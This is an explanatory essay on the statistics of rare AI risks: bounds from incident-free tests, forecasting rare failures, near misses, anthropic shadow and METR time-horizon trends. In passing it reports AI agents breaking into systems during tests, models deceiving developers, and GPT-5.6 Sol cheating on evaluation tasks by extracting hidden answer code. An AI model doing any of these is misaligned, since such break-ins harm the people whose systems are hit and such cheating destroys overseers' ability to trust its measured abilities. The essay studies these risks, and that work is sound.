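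A small test can find no incidents even when the underlying rate is substantial. The five other models in AISI's July test had no unauthorised actions in 44 runs, which is consistent with a combined rate of up to about 6.6%. In the supply-chain simulation, the attack rate was 0% for GPT-5.5 and 6.3% for Sol. If each model had 48 runs, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is safer than Sol.

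If reviewers miss half of all violations, a test that finds no violations gives an upper limit of 6/n instead of 3/n. The limit can rise much further if the runs are too similar. Suppose that 10,000 runs consist of 100 prompts with 100 attempts each, and that each prompt either always or never causes a failure. The repeated attempts then add no information, and the limit for a new prompt is about 3 in 100.

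The rule also covers only the kinds of situation the testers sampled. Before its break-ins came to light, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. Because n was zero for that scenario, clean results on other tests put no limit on the rate in that scenario.

### Forecasting failures that a test did not find

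The rule of three treats all clean runs alike, although some may have come much closer to failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use those differences to estimate how often a model will fail when it handles far more queries than the developer tested.

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many responses to the query or, for one exact response, by calculating it from the model's word probabilities. A query with a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer will usually not produce one in a test, but the model is closer to failing on that query than on one with a one-in-a-trillion chance.

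Most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger collection will usually contain more dangerous ones. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests how fast the maximum should grow. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and assume that among the highest scores, the score that one query in n exceeds lies on a straight line:

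log(1/n) = aψ + b

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger values of n. In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by the same amount. Suppose the top 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 1-in-1,000 query has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a division by 1.5, and continuing the pattern gives:

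| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability expected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer could therefore expect a serious problem at a million queries even if the test produced no harmful answers. Small risks can also add up even if no single query is especially dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a 1-in-50,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 86%.

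Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000, that figure rose to 86%.

The forecasts for the highest probability were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method still did better than fitting a log-normal curve to all the queries, which had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger less often, in 34% of cases compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. A developer could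 use the method to decide which risks to investigate, but should be wary of approving a release because one forecast looks low.

The method assumes that the test queries come from the same population as the real ones. Tests designed to provoke failure violate this assumption, so a developer would need past user queries or a small trial release. Even those might not match later use, because attackers adapt and people find new uses for a model. The experiments covered increases in the number of queries of at most a thousandfold. Jones and colleagues think the method could work for much larger increases, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold one.

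This test would also take a lot of computation to apply to the agent break-ins of 2026. Sampling 100 responses to each of 1,000 queries takes 100,000 runs, which is manageable for short answers. Anthropic's break-ins happened in runs lasting between about 10 and 34 hours, so even at 10 hours each, the same test would require a million hours of agent work. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the work by no longer sampling queries that are unlikely to be among the most dangerous. That would help, but a developer would still have to run an agent many times to learn which tasks to drop.

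## What do near misses, and the absence of catastrophe, tell us?

Near misses, events outside a test that come close to disaster, are much harder to count than accidents. An accident usually leaves an injured person, a bill or a damaged machine. A near miss is recorded only if someone notices it, imagines the harm that could have followed and has a reason to report it. The person best placed to notice it is often the one who made the mistake. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* adds that most people see near misses as false alarms until something bad happens.

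Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. The early sample of 100 cases from the AI Incident Database has 15 near misses, 41 harmful events and 44 unclear cases. Even if all the unclear cases were near misses, there would be only 1.4 for each harmful event, compared with more than four in the hospital study. The more likely explanation seems to be that most AI near misses never reach the database, though AI may instead produce fewer of them for each harmful event than hospitals do.

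### Getting people to report

America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots and other aviation workers to report close calls, including ones they had caused, so it had NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect the reports. NASA removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. According to Wei and Heim, this system has received more than two million reports since 1975, over a thousand times the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database.

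The reports help investigators find hazards but are a poor measure of how often those hazards occur, because the chance that a hazard is recorded depends partly on how well the FAA protects people who report.

A similar system for American railways, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much more willing to join. The developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, and their employees have almost no unions to help run such a scheme.

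Laws on AI mostly require companies to report harm, not near misses. Article 73 of the EU AI Act takes this approach, and so does California's law, with a narrow exception for models that deceive their developers. Under that exception, a developer would have to report an agent's failed attempt to break into a hospital only if the agent had also deceived the developer. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to report illegal content to the government, which can include content that has harmed nobody. But this requirement covers what a system generates, not accidents that an agent nearly caused.

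### An alarm in 1983

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. The AI Incident Database lists this as incident 27, and the Japanese version of the entry, *インシデント 27*, gives "All life on earth" as the affected party.

The entry's classifications conflict on whether it belongs in the database. One annotation reads "The system was not AI", but also links the technology directly to the near miss. A machine-made classification in the same entry lists AI as the cause. Another field is marked to show that the public sector was not using the system, although the Soviet military was.

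Suppose an AI system nearly starts a war next year, and someone asks whether "all historical data" contains a precedent. There is at least one if Petrov's alarm counts as an AI incident, but there may be none if it doesn't. If any computer error counts, there are more, since one of the 27 news reports attached to the entry has a headline about three computer glitches that created false nuclear alarms.

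The entry can also change an average. The whole-record average calculated earlier, 7.1 incidents a month, counts from 2012 and uses assumed figures for the older years. Counting from 1983 would lower it to about 2.3 if the database held few other incidents from between 1983 and 2012.

Whether to include the alarm depends on the question. It is a useful precedent for studying whether people will overrule a faulty automated warning, but it provides little evidence about whether modern AI systems are becoming more dangerous.

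### How people interpret a close call

Petrov's alarm is famous because people can easily imagine how it might have ended. But near misses often make people feel safer. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure.

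In further experiments, participants chose between a safer option and a riskier one. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone data on failures but left out the final paragraph, about earlier near misses, for the control group. Information about near misses led people to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Lowering that estimate might have been reasonable, but feeling safer without lowering it is harder to defend.

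*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) extended this research to natural disasters. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss involving a flood or hurricane.

People's reaction to a near miss depends on how they explain the good outcome. The researchers call a near miss "resilient" if people credit good preparation and "vulnerable" if they credit luck, so the same event can be either. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal*, which surveyed 298 people, found that some are more inclined than others to see near misses as vulnerable, and that this tendency predicts how they respond to a disaster scenario.

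The effect is not universal. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) found that near-losses changed insurance supply and demand when people had to anticipate what others would do, but did not change how individuals valued the risk. Much of the other evidence comes from hypothetical scenarios, so the effect could be larger or smaller among engineers reviewing real alarms.

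False reassurance may help explain why OpenAI missed warning signs before the July 2026 break-in. But investigators knew which warnings to look for because they knew what had followed. To judge how careless the company was, they would also need to know how many similar warnings had not led to an incident.

### When a near miss should worry us

In a near miss, a dangerous situation arose but ended without disaster. That it arose suggests that dangerous situations are common, while how it ended suggests that they are less deadly than people feared. Which of these matters more depends on what the analyst was unsure about.

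Suppose that a company has three near misses in a year and no disasters. The table compares a dangerous hypothesis with a safe one in three cases:

| What the analyst is unsure about | Dangerous hypothesis | Safe hypothesis | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often dangerous situations arise | 4 a year, 1 in 10 ends in disaster | 1 a year, 1 in 10 ends in disaster | 3.2 in favour of dangerous |
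| How often they end in disaster | 1 a year, 1 in 2 ends in disaster | 1 a year, 1 in 20 ends in disaster | 6.9 in favour of safe |
| Both | 4 a year, 1 in 2 ends in disaster | 1 a year, 1 in 20 ends in disaster | 2.2 in favour of safe |

In the top row, the good outcomes are equally likely under both hypotheses, so only the number of dangerous situations helps distinguish them. By the Poisson formula, the probability of exactly three such situations is 0.195 if the average is four and 0.061 if it is one. In the middle row, only the outcomes distinguish the hypotheses, because the number of situations is equally likely under both. The chance that all three end well is 0.5³ = 0.125 under the dangerous hypothesis and 0.95³ = 0.857 under the safe one.

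When both are uncertain, the three near misses are mildly reassuring. A year with no dangerous situations would have been more reassuring, favouring the safe hypothesis by a factor of 20, while a year in which one of the three situations ended in disaster would have been worse news. Five near misses would have favoured the dangerous hypothesis by a factor of about 2.1.

Investigating a near miss can show which row applies. If an agent failed to delete a company's records only because an engineer happened to be watching, the company knows that the next attempt would probably succeed, so the good outcome provides almost no reassurance.

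### Predicting accidents from near misses

Some safety managers have used near misses to predict how many serious accidents will happen. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), the American insurance-company engineer H. W. Heinrich estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. People usually draw this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. If the ratio were constant, 600 harmless accidents would imply two major injuries, and preventing half of the harmless accidents would prevent one of those injuries.

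The ratio of harmless accidents to minor injuries varies between settings. It is about ten to one in Heinrich's triangle, but less than five to one in the hospital study. The more serious objection is that harmless and disastrous events often have different causes, so the number of one can rise while the other falls.

For example, suppose a company's AI agents cause one serious loss for every 300 near misses involving deleted files, and one for every five involving break-ins. In the first year there are 600 file near misses and ten break-in near misses, so the company should expect four serious losses (two of each kind). The next year it halves the file near misses to 300, but the break-in near misses double to 20. The company should now expect five serious losses (one from deleted files and four from break-ins), even though total near misses have fallen from 610 to 320. If it assumed a constant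 ratio of serious losses to near misses, it would expect only about two.

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. An independent panel concluded that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

Better reporting causes a different error. If a new confidential reporting scheme doubles the number of recorded near misses, a manager who trusts the ratio of near misses to deaths will predict twice as many deaths. The ratio is more reliable when it covers a single mechanism and the reporting hasn't changed. A near miss can reveal a broken safeguard even if nobody knows the ratio.

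### Missing the ones that didn't survive

The worst accidents sometimes remove the people or organisations that would have reported them. Survivorship bias is the error of treating survivors as typical of the whole group. For example, a survey of the robotaxi companies still operating after Cruise withdrew would have missed the accident that led to the withdrawal.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 50% chance of a terrible accident, and only 10% of those that have one stay in business. On average, 500 companies avoid an accident and 50 survive one. An analyst who surveys the remaining 550 will find that 9.1% have had a terrible accident, although the true risk was 5.5 times as high.

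Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, apply the same arithmetic to humanity. In their example, there is a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption within a million years, and a 10% chance that humans would survive it. If P is the probability of the eruption and Q the probability of survival, the people alive afterwards will find an eruption in their past with probability

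PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 9.1%

The "anthropic shadow" is the part of possible history that nobody could observe, because it would have prevented the observers from existing. It grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier. If the chance of survival were 1% instead of 10%, the true probability would be about 50 times what survivors found. If nobody could survive, observers would never find such an event in their past, however likely it had been. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates of the probability of unsurvivable events that are based on the historical record.

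The physicists Hut and Rees argued that particle collider experiments would not destroy the Earth, because more energetic collisions in nature had not done so for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues criticise this argument on the grounds that if such a collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to notice.

### Survival is also evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning leaves out half the evidence. Life is more likely to survive where catastrophes are rare, so its survival suggests that they are rare.

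To see how the two effects cancel, imagine 1,000 violent planets, each with a 50% chance of an eruption, and 1,000 calm ones, each with a 5% chance. Life survives one eruption in ten on both kinds of planet.

| | Violent planets | Calm planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 950 |
| Eruption, life survives | 50 | 5 |
| Eruption, life ends | 450 | 45 |

The deadliness of eruptions makes no difference to what observers should conclude about their planet. Someone who finds an eruption in their planet's past is ten times as likely to live on a violent planet as on a calm one (50 to 5), and the ratio would still be ten if eruptions had killed nobody (500 to 50). Someone who finds no eruption is 1.9 times as likely to live on a calm planet as on a violent one (950 to 500), whether or not eruptions are deadly.

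A long record gives the same result. Thomas concludes that observers with a long enough record should trust the rate they see. Suppose that people find an eruption in one out of every 11 periods of a million years. By the reasoning of Ćirković and colleagues, the true chance of an eruption in each period might be one in two. Life would then have had only about a 1 in 156,000 chance of surviving 20 such periods, compared with 18% if the true chance is one in 11.

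The survey of companies really is biased, however. The analyst looked only for survivors and would have found some even in a very dangerous industry, so the companies' survival is weak evidence about the risk. Thomas makes the same point about a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. Their age is no evidence that the diet is healthy. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all had reached 100, that would be strong evidence.

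*Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar argument using Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival were no evidence of which gun the player picked, the player should not care which gun to use next. But players who plan to keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who plan to switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because switching means using the dangerous gun once.

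The same essay finds that the anthropic shadow can be defended by assuming that there are a great many inhabited planets, and that people should reason as if they were a random sample of only the observers at the same point in their planet's history. The second assumption is hard to justify, because it is unclear what "the same point" would mean on a planet where life evolved differently.

Thomas's argument also depends on the disputed premise that people should normally match their beliefs to known chances, even when the outcome affects how many observers will exist. Some philosophers would apply that rule before a person knows who they are or when they live, which can lead to different conclusions. Thomas's position seems more natural, since otherwise how we should reason about a coin toss could depend on its effect on the future population.

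### Which events could it affect?

Even if the objections fail, the anthropic shadow applies to few events. Ćirković and colleagues limit it to hazards that could have destroyed humanity or its ancestors, and whose frequency is uncertain and estimated mainly from the Earth's own record. Asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions qualify. Exploding stars are less affected, because astronomers can count them in other galaxies.

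The correction can also be modest. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in the state of space that would destroy any planet it reached, leaving no survivors. Thomas compares two estimates of the typical time between such events in our part of the universe. The ordinary method gives at least 4.5 billion years, and a method designed to avoid the shadow gives at least 2.5 billion.

Almost nothing in an AI incident database could have wiped out the people who maintain it. Petrov's alarm comes closest, but a nuclear war would probably have left some survivors, who could have recorded how it started. Ćirković and colleagues also note that we can usually learn little from the distant past about dangers that humans create.

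The absence of an AI catastrophe is weak evidence of safety because the record is short. Suppose that capable AI agents have been in wide use for two years. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of getting through both years without one is 98%. If the risk is 10% a year, the chance is still 81%. Two years without a catastrophe therefore favour the lower risk by a factor of only 1.2. Twenty such years would favour it by a factor of 6.7, but only if the agents and the ways people used them stayed the same. Years without a catastrophe under weaker agents are much less informative about stronger ones.

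## How unusual is a jump in AI capability?

The faster AI agents change, the less we can infer about new ones from a period with few incidents. Analysts judge a capability jump against the earlier trend, so how big the jump looks depends largely on the dates they use to fit that trend.

One widely used trend comes from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled human would need to do it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone.

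In January 2026 METR published a revised set of horizons, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). The horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023 and every 88.6 days since 2024. Over a year, those rates multiply it by 3.6, 6.9 and 17.

### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, 73 days later. METR's published horizons are 320 minutes for the first and 11 hours 59 minutes for the second. That is an increase of 2.25 times, or 1.17 doublings. The size of the jump in days is

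**days ahead of trend = doublings × doubling time − days elapsed**

Opus 4.6 was about 157 days ahead of the trend since 2019 (1.17 × 196.5 − 73), but only about 31 days ahead of the trend since 2024.

These sums mix two kinds of figure. On March 3, 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 320 minutes dates from before the correction and the 11 hours 59 minutes from after it. Aigazine, a news site, gives the uncorrected value for Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours, which makes the step 1.44 doublings:

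| Trend since | Doubling time | Days ahead, mixed figures | Days ahead, both uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 157 | 210 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 80 | 115 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 31 | 55 |

The mistake inflated the strongest models' horizons most, so with two corrected values the answer probably lies between the last two columns. That would put Opus 4.6 five to seven months ahead of the long trend and one to two months ahead of the recent one.

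The trend used to judge whether a model is unusual should not include that model. Akimov's fit in the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* covers only the latest six months and includes Opus 4.6. It gives a doubling time of 45.5 days, and by that trend Opus 4.6 arrived about a week late. At the same rate, the horizon would grow 260-fold in a year, which shows how little can be concluded from a six-month fit. Poleg's *The Task Horizon*, a later tracker that runs to April 2026, gives a doubling time of about 188 days over the whole record and 129 days since 2023, close to the January figures.

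The horizon estimates are also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and the uncorrected interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 6 to 98 hours. The estimated step between the two models is 1.44 doublings, compared with the 0.82 predicted by the trend since 2024. If the two errors were independent, the margin on that step would be about 2.3 doublings either way. The margin is smaller than that because both models attempted the same tasks, so their errors partly cancel, but an excess of 0.62 doublings is still weak evidence of a departure from the recent trend.

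### A handful of long tasks

METR's January suite had 228 tasks. Only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. Near h, its success rate drops by only about ten percentage points each time the task length doubles, so raising the success rate by five points there would lengthen the 50% horizon by about 40%.

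With a curve this shallow, better results on easy tasks can lower the estimated horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

METR also tried leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few AI research tasks on which it had done far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon.

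If Opus 4.5's horizon stays at 320 minutes without the public tasks, Opus 4.6 is only about 11 days ahead of the long trend and 35 days behind the recent one. If the March correction lowered Opus 4.5's value by the full 20%, Opus 4.6 is 75 days ahead of the long trend and 6 days behind the recent one. In both cases, leaving out the public tasks moves Opus 4.6 from ahead of the recent trend to behind it.

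The task lengths are also subject to a selection effect. METR had to guess some of them, and it estimates that about 80% of its guesses were within a factor of four of the truth. The longest tasks on the list are therefore likely to be ones whose length it overestimated, just as the top scorers on a noisy exam are likely to have been lucky. A rough adjustment lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR cannot rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

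In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the original time horizon study's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of these measurements. That seems right for comparisons between two models, but imprecision is much less likely to account for the growth in time horizons of several thousandfold since 2019.

### When models outgrow the test

A test cannot measure a jump that goes past its hardest tasks. METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so a model with a 100-hour horizon and one with a 1,000-hour horizon could get similar scores. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the suite nearly saturated, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

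As models approach the maximum score on a test, their scores can rise more slowly even if progress hasn't slowed. An evaluator who then switches to a harder test may suddenly find differences that the old test had hidden, and these can be mistaken for a jump in capability.

Evaluators must also choose how to score cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR said Sol's measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. A lower horizon for Sol than for an earlier model could therefore reflect stricter scoring, weaker ability or both.

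METR also skips some models, and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable ones. When an evaluator skips a model, two ordinary steps can look like one large one. Measuring the step in days ahead of trend avoids this problem, because the trend predicts a larger step over the longer gap between the remaining models.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 20. It describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

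### Finding a bend after seeing the data

The three doubling times suggest that progress sped up around 2024. Statisticians check this with a breakpoint test. They plot the logarithm of the horizon against the date, so that steady doubling makes a straight line. Then they compare how well the data fit one straight line and a line that bends at the suspected date. The bent line always fits at least as well, so they test whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain.

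Suppose there are 11 models. The squared distances from the straight line add up to 3.0, and a bend at the start of 2024 cuts the total to 1.8. The bent line has three parameters, which leaves 11 − 3 = 8 degrees of freedom. The test statistic is

F = (3.0 − 1.8) / (1.8 / 8) ≈ 5.3

If there were no bend, and the analyst picked the date without looking at the data, F would be this large about 5% of the time. For an analyst who tries ten dates and reports the best one, the chance of a false alarm is well above 5%, though below 40% because neighbouring dates share most of their data. The search also exaggerates the size of the change, because it tends to select the date at which random errors make the two slopes differ most.

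An analyst can correct for the search by simulating many data sets without a bend and running the same search on each. Another option is to write down the suspected trend and wait for new models, as METR in effect did. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, METR's original report in March 2025 noted that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, although only six data points supported the idea.

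Later models can test that idea. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. Over those nine months, a seven-month doubling time would have produced a horizon of about 146 minutes, a five-month one 209 minutes and a three-month one 480 minutes. METR's older task suite gives almost the same growth, from 56 to 289 minutes, so the new tasks don't explain the increase. Both horizons are uncertain, but these results support the faster trend.

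The size of the acceleration is less clear, because the trend since 2024 starts from a low point. METR's values for the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 are 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, which is almost no progress. A trend that starts just after this standstill looks steeper than one that includes it. The faster pace may also not last. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once developers already spend a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

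Epoch AI found a similar bend in its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Chance is a less likely explanation when two measures bend at about the same time, although these two cover many of the same models. If Epoch AI chose April 2024 because the data bent there, the 90% figure is probably somewhat too high.

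Some trend estimates keep changing as new models arrive. The UK AI Security Institute first estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. It later revised this to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the revised trend. Over one year, task length would grow 2.8 times at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second. A model exactly on the second trend would by then be more than eight months ahead of the first. Anyone reporting a jump in hacking ability should therefore say which version of the trend it exceeded.

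### Was Claude Mythos off trend?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and people disagreed about whether it was an exceptional leap. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims of rapid AI progress, argued that it was in line with the existing trend.

The time horizon can't settle the dispute. METR put Mythos at 16 hours or more, about two months after Opus 4.6's 12 hours. At exactly 16 hours, Mythos would be about three weeks ahead of the long trend and three weeks behind the recent one, but the true value could be far higher.

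Even an exact score for Mythos would not show whether progress had made a single step and then continued at its old speed, or had sped up. Suppose an index had been rising by ten points a year, and Mythos scored 4.5 points above the trend in April 2026. A one-time step would explain this, but so would a rate that rose to 19 points a year in October 2025. By October 2026, the index would still be 4.5 points above the old trend after a single step, but nine points above it at the faster rate.

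METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, provides evidence from later models. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

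That result includes models that Anthropic has not released, three of which finished training between July and October. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the view that there was a step at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace is defensible with public models alone, but doesn't fit once the internal models are included. The internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from an earlier 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model.

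Adding internal models to a comparison can mislead if analysts don't date all the models the same way. Companies finish training a model before they release it, so if an analyst dates older models by release and newer ones by the end of training, the newer ones will seem to have arrived too early, even if the pace of progress never changed.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace afterwards look like acceleration. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. Outsiders cannot examine much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

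Epoch AI's index is relevant to the slow-baseline caveat. If the frontier had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, METR's baseline of March 2024 to October 2025 was fast by earlier standards. If the two indexes were comparable, Anthropic's recent pace would be about 3.6 times the industry's pace before 2024 (1.9 × 1.9). They aren't fully comparable, because one covers a single company, which can accelerate by catching up with its rivals while the industry's best score keeps rising at the same rate.

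Marcus could still be right in one sense, because if Anthropic's pace increased in October 2025, Mythos may have been close to the new trend, though well above the old one. People who think Mythos was on trend and people who think progress sped up might then disagree only about when the trend began. The evidence now favours a faster pace at Anthropic over a one-off jump with Mythos, but this conclusion depends heavily on internal data.

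### Tests built from failures

Researchers usually build new AI tests from tasks that current models fail, since a test that every model passes can't rank them. Scores on a new test therefore start low, and they can rise quickly even when underlying ability improves steadily.

The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a test that people can solve, rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. Suppose that ability improved steadily, so that the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grew by the same factor every month. Over six equal steps, the score would have been:

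0.5% → 1.3% → 3.4% → 8.4% → 19% → 39% → 63%

The first two steps add fewer than three points in total, while the last one adds 24. A journalist who saw only the final two months would report a jump, even though the example assumes that nothing sped up.

Over the same period, Epoch AI's composite index kept rising at close to its earlier rate. The two results are compatible, because the index combines many tests, including some where progress is slow and some that models have already mastered. A composite index is the better guide to general progress, but it can hide a real jump in one dangerous skill, so a developer worried about hacking should still look at a hacking test.

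Some of the early gain on a new test is regression to the mean. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 tasks on a model that always solves 500 of them, has a 30% chance of solving each of another 300, and never solves the remaining 200. The researcher keeps the roughly 410 tasks that the model fails on one attempt. If the same model tries those again, it will solve about 63 of them, raising its score from 0% to 15% without any change in the model.

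Revising a test can change the trend as well. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days, mostly because of the new mix of tasks. METR thinks the new suite is better, which is plausible, but comparing an old horizon from the first suite with a new one from the second would exaggerate the growth.

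Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to the kind of task used in all of these tests. Researchers need tasks with clear right answers so that they can score thousands of attempts automatically, and such tasks are tidier than most real work. Naam cites OpenAI data on the length of real research task that its models completed 80% of the time. That length grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

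This selection would bias estimates of the level of ability even if the estimated trend were correct. If models could always do real tasks a tenth as long as the benchmark tasks, the time horizons for both would double at the same rate. Naam's data matter more because they suggest that the growth rates differ too. But the data come from one company over a few months, the kind of short window that produced the 45.5-day doubling time for Opus 4.6.

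### Jumps in the history of technology

Jumps in other technologies provide a broader comparison set. The research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which a technology suddenly moved far ahead of its past trend, and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. It found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that clearly equalled more than a century of progress on at least one measure, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain.

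These counts show that enormous jumps can happen, but they don't establish a base rate. AI Impacts mostly examined trends that someone already suspected contained a jump, so jumps are probably much more common in its sample than in technology generally. An event also qualified if it stood out on any one measure, which gave each technology several chances.

By this standard, Opus 4.6 was a tiny jump. Even with both horizons uncorrected, it was only 210 days (0.6 years) ahead of the long trend. At a doubling time of 196.5 days, a jump worth ten years of progress would multiply the horizon by about 390,000, taking it from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to about two million hours.

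Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them look small in fast-moving fields. A sudden doubling equals about 70 years of progress for a technology that improves by 1% a year, but only about half a year on METR's long trend. This measure is useful for asking how much warning people would have had, but the size of the improvement matters more for the effects of a jump. A doubling of hacking ability could be dangerous even if the old trend would have reached it six months later.

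### What did people expect?

Recorded forecasts are another comparison set. They can account for things a fitted line leaves out, such as a planned increase in computing power, and nobody can adjust them after the result is known. Comparing a result with them shows how far it departed from what people expected, which isn't always the same as how far it departed from the trend.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants predicted progress in AI. Superforecasters, who had excellent records on earlier questions, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The result surprised both groups, though the experts had thought it about 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters had.

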